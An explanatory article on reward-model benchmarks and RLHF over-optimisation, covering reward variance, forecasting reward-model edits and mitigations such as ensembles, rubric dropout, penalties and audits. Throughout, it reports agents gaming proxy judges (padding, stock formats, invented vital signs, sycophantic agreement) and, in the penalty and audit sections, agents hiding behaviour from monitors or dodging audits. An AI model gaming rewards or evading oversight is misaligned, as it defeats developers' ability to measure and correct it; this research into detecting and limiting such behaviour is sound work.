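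Scores on the original RewardBench were negatively correlated with the ratings, but this doesn't show that a high score does harm. The researchers had deliberately picked models that did well on RewardBench, and small differences among top models may be mostly noise. The positive correlation of 0.77 is also uncertain, because with only nine models its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.95, and the researchers selected it from many measures.

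Best-of-16 sampling, in which the reward model picks one of 16 answers, requires no training, so Malik and colleagues could test 113 reward models with it. The correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and the quality of the selected answers was 0.87. The researchers also trained agents with PPO on 17 of the reward models, but the relationship with benchmark scores was much weaker there. Among reward models that suited the agent, those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced about the same result.

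Some of the highest-scoring reward models produced clearly worse agents when used to train Tulu 3. These reward models were built on Llama 3.1 Instruct, a different assistant made from the same original Llama model. Training the reward model on different prompts from the agent's also made the agent worse. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the recipe of a top reward model to their own agent's model, rather than download the finished reward model. They say a good accuracy score is necessary for training but not sufficient.

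Other benchmarks show a similar pattern. Liu, Yao and colleagues tested only four reward models and found a correlation of 0.55 between RM-Bench scores and the results of PPO training, just short of statistical significance. *UXBench Pro* (2026) notes that RMB, a benchmark covering 49 real-world scenarios, also found only a weak link between pairwise accuracy and the quality of the resulting agents.

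### A perfect ranking that teaches slowly

Accuracy doesn't measure the distance between scores, but training depends on that distance. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies this through reward variance, the variance of the scores a reward model gives to one agent's replies to the same prompt.

In this invented example, two reward models score four replies from 0 to 1 and rank them in the same, correct order. One of the replies is gibberish, which the agent almost never produces.

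| Reply | How often the agent gives it | Score from model 1 | Score from model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Almost never | 0 | 0 |
| Poor | 25% | 0.10 | 0.97 |
| Fair | 50% | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Good | 25% | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| **Reward variance** | | **0.08** | **0.00005** |

Both models have an accuracy of 100%. But the good reply scores 0.40 above the agent's average with model 1 and only 0.01 above it with model 2, so each RLOO update with model 2 pushes the agent towards the good reply 1/40 as strongly. Nearly all of the range in model 2's scores is between gibberish and everything else, which doesn't help train the agent because the agent doesn't write gibberish.

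With a KL penalty, more training does not remove the difference. At β = 0.1, the ideal policy gives the good reply 96% of the time under model 1 and only 28% of the time under model 2. Multiplying model 2's scores by 40 or switching to GRPO would fix this example, but with a real reward model, either change would also magnify small errors.

Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to improve an agent by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the reward variance, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes the minimum time 10 times longer. They also proved, for a simplified agent with one adjustable number per reply, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks nearly every pair of replies wrongly. The inaccurate model only has to score one good reply much higher than all the others.

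The researchers then tested the idea on an agent with 2.8 billion parameters, using an existing reward model to represent true quality. They trained five proxies and made a sixth by squeezing the true scores closer together without changing their order. The sixth was perfectly accurate, but true quality rose much more slowly when the agent trained on it than on less accurate proxies. After one pass through the prompts, improvement in true quality correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the agent's own replies. The negative correlation is partly due to the squeezed model, and the researchers note that the relationship can differ with other reward models. An average of variance and accuracy predicted improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94.

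For the first few passes, the agent improved faster with some proxies than with the true scores. With longer training, this advantage disappeared, as true quality levelled off sooner with the proxies and sometimes fell. High variance also didn't help without accuracy. In a second experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gains in its own score, but these didn't carry over to true quality.

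Reward variance depends on both the reward model and the agent, since a model that gives clearly different scores to one agent's replies may give nearly equal scores to another's. The most effective of the public reward models differed from one agent to the next. This could partly explain why Malik and colleagues got poor results from mismatched reward models.

Accuracy depends on the agent as well. One of the five proxies, trained only on pairs of replies from other models, was right on 76.2% of such pairs but only 58.7% of pairs written by the agent. Another, trained only on the agent's replies, scored 63.0% on other models' pairs and 66.0% on the agent's. A standard benchmark uses other models' replies, so it would probably rank the first proxy higher, but the researchers found that proxies with this profile worked poorly for training and tended to cause reward hacking. Developers can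 avoid choosing the wrong proxy by sampling replies from their own agent and measuring both accuracy and variance on them.

Best-of-n uses only the ranking of outputs, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal there, however close together its scores are. This helps explain why benchmark accuracy predicts best-of-n results much better than it predicts training results.

### Forecasting the effect of a change

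A test of reliability has to involve some optimisation. Frick and colleagues included a test with mild optimisation in their benchmark. They collected 32 answers to each of 2,555 questions with checkable answers, then recorded how often the answer a reward model scored highest was correct as the number of candidates rose from 1 to 32. On a set of programming problems, many reward models got worse as the number rose. The test takes little compute, but best-of-32 moves the policy by at most 2.5 nats, and reinforcement learning can move it much further.

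Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, tried to predict the results of training itself. Developers often edit a reward model to remove a bad habit, for example by penalising length, and find out only after a training run whether the edit worked. The researchers' forecast for a feature $f$ of the agent's replies, such as the number of headers, is

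$$\Delta s \approx \kappa\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}_x(f, \Delta r)\big].$$

Here $\Delta s$ is the change in the feature's average, $\Delta r$ is a reply's new score minus its old one, and $\kappa$ is a positive number that reflects how far training goes. The covariance is calculated among replies to the same prompt, then averaged over prompts, because adding a constant to every score for a prompt does not affect the agent's behaviour.

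For the ideal policy under a KL penalty, $\kappa$ is $1/\beta$, by the same reasoning that linked changes in true quality to its covariance with the score. Early in training, $\kappa$ is roughly the learning rate times the number of steps. The forecast requires only the current agent's replies and the two sets of scores, not the updated policy that the Price equation requires.

Suppose a developer edits a reward model to discourage headers, and the agent writes these four replies to a prompt:

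| Reply | Headers | Words | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 200 | +0.01 |
| 2 | 0 | 400 | +0.03 |
| 3 | 4 | 200 | −0.03 |
| 4 | 4 | 400 | −0.01 |

The average change in score is zero, so each feature's covariance with that change is the average product of the change and the feature's distance from its mean. For headers, this is $(-0.02 - 0.06 - 0.06 - 0.02)/4 = -0.04$. For words, it is $(-1 + 3 + 3 - 1)/4 = +1$. With $\kappa = 40$, the forecast is 1.6 fewer headers per reply, as the developer wanted, but also 40 more words.

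To test the formula, the researchers started with six agents already trained for 600 steps in the set-up of *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. They made eight edited reward models, which raised or lowered the scores for different combinations of headers and bold text, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources. A ninth, unedited model served as a control. The researchers fixed every forecast before the first run, then trained each agent on each reward model for 200 steps, for a total of 54 runs.

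Two of the edits made replies so long that many hit the length limit, and the researchers excluded both under a rule they had written in advance. With four features each, the other six edits gave 24 changes to predict. For 20 of these, the forecast had the same sign for all six agents, and all 20 went in the predicted direction. The forecasts also explained 82% of the standardised change in headers, list markers and length. Including the two excluded edits would have raised this to 83%.

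A simpler method, which measures how much a reply's score drops when a program deletes a feature, explained only 50%. It missed almost all of the change in length. An edit that favours headers also tends to raise the scores of the long replies that contain them, and deleting the headers doesn't reveal this.

The 82% slightly overstates how well the method predicts, because the researchers fitted $\kappa$ to the results of the same runs. In a stricter test, they used the fitted values to predict what would happen when they replaced the reward model with one of three better ones, trained on more data. The predictions got all seven consistent directions right and explained 66% of the change. All the experiments used an agent with 1.7 billion parameters, so nobody knows yet how well the method works for much larger agents.

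### When the forecast expires

Developers care most about whether an edit improves true quality, so Wang, Zhang and colleagues applied the same formula to the gap between proxy and gold reward. Between steps 20 and 30, the forecast effects of the six edits on this gap had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the actual effects. By steps 160 to 200, the correlation had fallen to −0.77.

The edit with the best forecast lowered the scores for headers and raised them for lists. It narrowed the gap by 0.03 standard deviations at first, but by the end it had widened the gap by 0.23, more than any other edit. A short trial run would have been just as misleading, because the actual ranking of the edits also reversed between step 25 and step 200. The same reversal happened with GRPO.

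By contrast, the three better reward models all narrowed the gap, as predicted, and kept the same order to the end. The reversal may therefore be specific to certain edits, particularly those that lower the score of something the agent already does a lot. Agents moved furthest from their starting policy after such edits. When the researchers tested this explanation in new runs, agents again moved further, but gold reward didn't fall in step with the distance, so the cause remains unclear.

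The formula describes the agent's incentives at the start of training, and these change as the agent changes. In the new runs, the researchers recalculated the covariance after 400 steps of training on a reward model that gave formatting lower scores. With a strong KL penalty, the incentive to remove formatting had doubled. With a weaker penalty, it had become an incentive to add formatting. Developers can repeat the calculation at checkpoints to catch such changes, but they can't yet predict them before training starts.

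## Methods that limit over-optimisation

Developers can limit over-optimisation by changing how they use the score, which outputs they label or the reward the agent receives during training. They can also have a better judge check some of the outputs. These methods all take extra work, so they are only worth using if they work better than the simplest remedy, which is to stop optimising in time.

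### Stopping in time

In early stopping, a developer saves copies of the agent during training, grades each with a judge that plays no part in the training, and keeps the best one. The judge can be expensive because it grades few outputs. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to answer medical questions, with the cheap model gpt-4o-mini scoring every reply against a rubric. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost 20 times as much, graded the agent on a separate set of questions every 20 steps. Sonnet's score, which served as the gold score, peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while gpt-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72%. Early stopping would have kept the copy from near step 240.

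In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had much the same effect on the gold score as early stopping. Limiting KL divergence may not help if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed.

Stopping early does not correct the reward model's errors. In the three-reply example, best-of-n performed best at n = 6 but still returned the harmful reply 6% of the time. A more elaborate method is therefore useful if it can improve on the best result from stopping early, or if the developer has no trustworthy judge to show when to stop.

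### Lowering the score where reward models disagree

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same output. If the models make different mistakes, an output that one of them scores too highly should get a lower score from the others. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) considered three ways to combine the scores: taking the average, taking the lowest, and subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average.

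Suppose all five models in an ensemble give the good reply B a score of 1. Two of them give the harmful reply C a score of 3, and the other three give it 0.

| How the scores are combined | Reply B | Reply C |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 | 1.2 |
| Median | 1 | 0 |
| Lowest | 1 | 0 |
| Average minus one standard deviation | 1 | −0.27 |

Averaging isn't enough here, but the other three rules put B first. If all five models made the same mistake, C would score 3 under every rule.

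Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, examined how often reward models share mistakes. They trained five language models from scratch that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then trained five reward models from each, again varying only the seed. Training on preference pairs fixes only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so each reward model's scores could be offset by a different constant for each prompt. To make the scores comparable, they added a small term to the loss that pushed the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

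The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But two models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 candidates was best, for both summaries and conversations. Models with the same pretraining made more of the same errors and tended to overrate the same outputs. Ensembles whose members differed in pretraining therefore worked better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and both worked better than single models.

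Even the more varied ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking. Agents trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, agents trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long, and assistants overused stock answer formats. The models in each ensemble had all learned from the same preference data, so they could easily share its biases.

An ensemble also takes a lot of compute, because the developer has to train and run several large models. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, instead build the uncertainty into one model. They treat both the scalar head's weights and the numbers it multiplies as uncertain, and push most of them towards zero so that the score depends on a few features. They report much less over-optimisation. However, such a model could still learn a bias that runs through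 all the labels as if it were a real preference.

Methods that allow for errors in the score can be too cautious. In the comparison where planning for the worst plausible reward model gave a lower peak than PPO, Wang and colleagues attributed the result to how such methods measure the worst case. Suppose two replies score 1 and 0, and the errors in the two scores could total up to 2 points. Always giving the first reply could have a true value as low as −1, while giving each reply half the time could have a true value no lower than −0.5. The cautious method therefore gives each reply half the time, regardless of which scored higher.

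Wang and colleagues instead minimise worst-case regret, where regret is how far the agent falls short of the best policy for whichever reward turns out to be true. The even split has a worst-case regret of 1.5, because the first reply might be worth 3 and the agent would give it only half the time. Always giving the first reply lowers this to 1. Giving it 75% of the time achieves the minimum, 0.75, so the agent hedges but still favours the higher-scoring reply. In training, the method adds a bonus to the scores of high-scoring replies that the agent rarely gives.

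This method raised the gold reward by 1.43 at its peak, compared with 1.27 for ordinary GRPO. Two ensemble methods reached only 0.94 and 1.00, so stopping ordinary GRPO at its peak would have worked better than either. However, the agent had only 0.5 billion parameters, and the proxy and gold models were two sizes of the same type of network. The researchers also tuned the settings with a stronger reward model, which a developer may not have.

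### Retraining between rounds

Training the reward model on more labels is a more direct remedy. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* reports best-of-64 tests in which 42% of the gain in proxy score had no matching gain in gold score when the reward models were trained on 5,000 comparisons. That share fell to 25% with 20,000 comparisons and 17% with 80,000.

Developers can also collect the new labels on the agent's latest outputs, retrain the reward model and optimise again. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula for reinforcement learning. They assumed that the constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that the distances $d$ add up. If $k$ rounds each cover a distance of $d/k$, the total gold score is

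$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha-\beta\ln\frac{d}{k}\right)=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d)+\beta d\ln k.$$

The first term is the score from a single round, so the predicted gain is $\beta d \ln k$. With the invented constants used earlier ($\beta = 0.2$ and a peak at $d = 7.39$), two rounds add 1.02 to the peak score of 1.48, and four rounds add 2.05. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, so each additional round adds less than the one before. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds.

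*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* reports results from four rounds of RLHF on a small agent with 410 million parameters. In each round, a gold model labelled new pairs of outputs for 1,000 instructions. Gains faded after about three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after four with every setting tested.

The settings still made a large difference to the gold score. Training each new reward model on the labels from all rounds so far worked far better than using only the latest labels or a fixed-size sample, although it takes more computation with every round. Restarting the agent from its original weights was the safest choice, because agents that continued from earlier weights often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. However, a restart discards the progress from earlier rounds. The distances also don't accumulate as Gao and colleagues assumed, so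 these results don't test their formula directly.

Full retraining is slow, so *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a small update to the reward model after every training step. The reward model also takes as input the agent's hidden states, the numbers the agent computes as it processes a reply. The update changes only the final scoring layer and the part that combines the hidden states with the reward model's own representation of the reply. On one conversation benchmark, this method raised the agent's win rate by 5.2 to 8.0 points. But the update uses no new human labels. It treats the highest-scoring reply in each group as the better one and the lowest-scoring as the worse, so if the reward model overrates a reply, the update can reinforce the mistake.

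### Labelling what the agent might come to favour

If a developer can afford only one batch of expert labels, the choice of outputs to label matters a great deal, because outputs from the untrained agent seldom include the ones that the judge overrates. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) proposes envelope sampling, a method for finding outputs that the agent could favour after training.

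The developer first trains the agent against the uncorrected judge. Let $s$ be the probability that this trained agent gives a particular output. If the output's true reward were higher than the judge's score by $\sigma$, and all the other scores were right, training on the true reward would multiply the output's odds by $e^{\sigma/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is again the strength of the KL penalty. Its probability would then be

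$$\frac{s}{s+(1-s)\,e^{-\sigma/\beta}}.$$

If $\sigma$ is set to the largest error the developer wants to allow for, this is the highest probability the output could reach. Envelope sampling selects outputs for labelling in proportion to this probability, then uses the labels to correct the judge before the real training begins.

In the three-reply example, with $\beta = 1$ and an allowance for errors of up to 5 points, envelope sampling selects the harmful reply C 32% of the time, compared with 1% for the untrained agent. This raises the chance that a batch of eight labels includes C from 8% to 96%.

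Dandapanthula and colleagues also analysed a simplified case with one good output and many rare bad ones that the judge overrates. If 100 equally likely bad outputs together make up 1% of the agent's outputs, and each label corrects the score of only the output it describes, labelling every bad output at least once takes about 52,000 samples from the original agent on average. Sampling all 101 outputs with equal probability, as envelope sampling roughly does here, takes about 520. The researchers proved that no other way of choosing outputs can do much better. The advantage is larger in this case than it would normally be, because a label on one invented fact would normally teach a real judge something about others.

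In the first experiment, the user suggested a wrong answer to trivia questions and the judge rewarded agreement. The agent originally gave the wrong answer 3.1% of the time, and optimising against the judge raised this to 37.7%. The error rate was still above 33% with 256 labels on the original agent's outputs, but fell to 2.1% with 256 labels chosen by envelope sampling.

In a more realistic experiment, a language model with 4 billion parameters wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge rewarded complete notes, including ones that recorded vital signs nobody had mentioned. The researchers corrected this by having another model rewrite the judge's rubric using eight labelled notes.

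| Agent | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality of notes (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Trained after labelling the original agent's notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Trained after envelope sampling | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Envelope sampling prevented the damage, but overall quality was hardly better than before training. The quality scores came from another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, because the researchers couldn't get physicians to review thousands of notes. The method also assumes that the true reward is reasonably close to the judge's score, which the developer usually can't check.

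### Dropping criteria at random

Some methods change the reward during training. Yang and colleagues' Rubric Dropout removes a random 30% to 50% of a rubric's criteria at each step, always leaving at least three. It scores all replies to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable.

The aim is to make shortcuts less reliable. Suppose two replies each lead their group by 4 points on the full rubric. One gets all 4 from a single criterion, and the other gets 1 point from each of four criteria. If each criterion has an even chance of being kept, both replies lead by 2 points on average. But the first reply's lead is either 4 or 0, with a standard deviation of 2, while the second's has a standard deviation of 1. An exploit that satisfies one criterion therefore gives the agent a noisier signal than a broad improvement does. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition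 and don't claim to have shown that this is why the method works.

In the medical experiment, the gold score averaged 28.2% over the last third of training without dropout and 30.1% with half the criteria dropped. The difference was larger in a second experiment, on science questions, where the score was 50.4% without dropout and 57.4% with it. Without dropout, late replies consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and on the science questions they all ran to the maximum length.

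Dropout slowed the decline in both experiments but didn't stop it. In the medical experiment, the agent peaked at 31.2% without dropout and 31.5% with it. On the science questions, the agent trained without dropout peaked at 67.5%, about 14 points above where the agent trained with dropout finished. Dropout is most useful when a developer can't tell when to stop training.

Removing too many criteria also hurts. At 60% dropout, the late medical score was slightly worse than with no dropout, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered every aspect of quality. Giving extra weight to the criteria on which replies differed most was worse still, at 27.0%. Rubrics often repeat a requirement, and if three criteria express the same requirement, dropping half the criteria independently removes all three only about one time in eight. Dropping similar criteria together worked better. No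 form of dropout can add a criterion that is missing from the rubric.

### Writing penalties as exploits appear

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) introduces Dynalize, a method that adds penalties to the reward during training. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 of the agent's recent replies and their scores, looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage, and writes at most one new penalty. A smaller model checks every reply against all the active penalties. Each one that applies lowers the reward by 0.5, so a reply that scores 3 and triggers two penalties gets a reward of 2. Dynalize removes a penalty when none of the agent's sampled replies trigger it any more.

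The researchers trained agents for clinical counselling and creative writing, then graded them on separate benchmarks.

| Task | Reward | Best score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling | With penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Creative writing | Reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Creative writing | With penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Unlike Rubric Dropout, the penalties clearly raised the peak, so early stopping alone would not have done as well. The same language model wrote the penalties and graded the counselling benchmark, which could have favoured the method, but the advantage was similar when a different model graded the replies. In counselling, the replies improved most in how natural they sounded, as one would expect, since many of the penalties targeted stock phrases. The other four categories improved less.

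Without penalties, about 60% of the counselling agent's replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost all of the creative-writing agent's stories contained the word "galactic". Neither word is harmful in a single reply, and a reward model that scores one reply at a time can't detect how often the agent uses it.

Baldo and colleagues also tested whether retraining the reward model would remove the need for penalties. They added about 15,000 preference pairs in which the rejected reply showed one of the habits they had found. The reward model's accuracy rose only from 78.5% to 78.6%. The agent trained on it still got better and then worse, though it exploited mostly different weaknesses.

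Dynalize can act only after a bad habit has appeared often enough for the large model to notice, and checking every reply makes training more expensive. A more serious objection is that a penalty may teach the agent to hide a behaviour instead of giving it up, as happened in Baker and colleagues' experiment with a reasoning monitor. The agent avoids the penalty whenever the judge fails to detect the behaviour. It can't hide a habit like starting with "Okay" without stopping it, but it could reword a misleading claim so that the judge misses it. Baldo and colleagues measured the decline in bad habits with the same judge that had applied the penalties, so hidden versions would have counted as gone. The higher benchmark scores suggest that much of the improvement was real, though the benchmarks' judges could also miss a well-hidden problem.

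### Auditing a share of the outputs

A better judge may be too expensive to score every output but affordable for some of them. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* describes an experiment with such audits, using the Qwen agent and the Qwen proxy. Each reply had a fixed chance $p$ of an audit. Unaudited replies earned the proxy score $z_p$, and audited ones earned

$$z_g - F\max(0,\ z_p-z_g-\tau).$$

Here $z_g$ is the gold score, $F$ sets the size of the penalty, and $\tau$ is the tolerance for overrating, which only 10% of the original agent's replies exceeded. If a reply has a proxy score of 2 and a gold score of 0.5, the proxy overrates it by 1.5 points, which is 1 point more than a tolerance of 0.5. An audit then changes the reply's reward from 2 to −49.5 if $F = 50$, or to −4.5 if $F = 5$.

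The researchers kept $pF$ equal to 1, so that a reply overrated by a given amount faced the same average fine at every audit rate. A classic economic model of crime predicts that these penalties deter equally well. The researchers compared the agents by having two language models not used in training judge how often each agent's replies beat the original agent's.

| Method | Replies audited | Fine $F$ | Win rate over the original agent |
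|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | 0% | | 66.6% |
| Rare, severe audits | 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| Moderate audits | 5% | 20 | about 71% |
| Frequent, mild audits | 20% | 5 | 71.4% |
| Audits without fines | 5% | 0 | 68.0% |
| Targeted audits | 8.2% | 20 | 73.1% |
| Length penalty | 0% | | 60.4% |
| Lower of two proxy scores | 0% | | 61.4% |

Frequent mild audits worked better than rare severe ones, and the win rate rose by about 4 points for every tenfold increase in the audit rate. The researchers think this is partly because a rare, enormous fine lets a few replies dominate an update. More frequent audits also give the agent more gold scores to learn from, but audits without fines helped only a little, so the fines seem to account for most of the benefit. Rare severe audits reduced reward hacking, measured as the share of the proxy gain that had no matching gold gain, from 41% to 20%, but hardly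 improved the agent.

Targeted audits checked replies that the Qwen proxy scored much higher than a Llama proxy did. They had the highest win rate of the audits tested, but improved the agent about as much per audit as random ones. The researchers set the rule to check 5% of replies, but the rate rose to 8.2% as the two proxies disagreed more during training. A small excess of replies also fell just below the level of disagreement that triggered an audit, as one would expect if the agent were learning to avoid audits. This excess was 3.6 percentage points larger than with random audits, but the confidence interval for the difference just included zero.

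The two common fixes at the bottom of the table did worse than doing nothing. The length penalty cut replies to 152 tokens, perhaps removing useful content along with the padding. Forecasting the penalty's effects before training might have revealed the problem. The other fix, an ensemble, trained the agent on the lower of the Qwen and Llama proxies' scores, and replies grew to 728 tokens. The proxies' original training differed, but that wasn't enough to make the ensemble work, perhaps because both had learned from the same labels, favoured long replies and couldn't check facts.

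All these results come from one small agent. It produced about 307,000 replies during training, so auditing 5% of them required around 15,000 gold scores. That is easy when reward models supply the scores, but collecting them from people would be a substantial labelling project, about a quarter of the size of Stiennon and colleagues' collection of summary comparisons.
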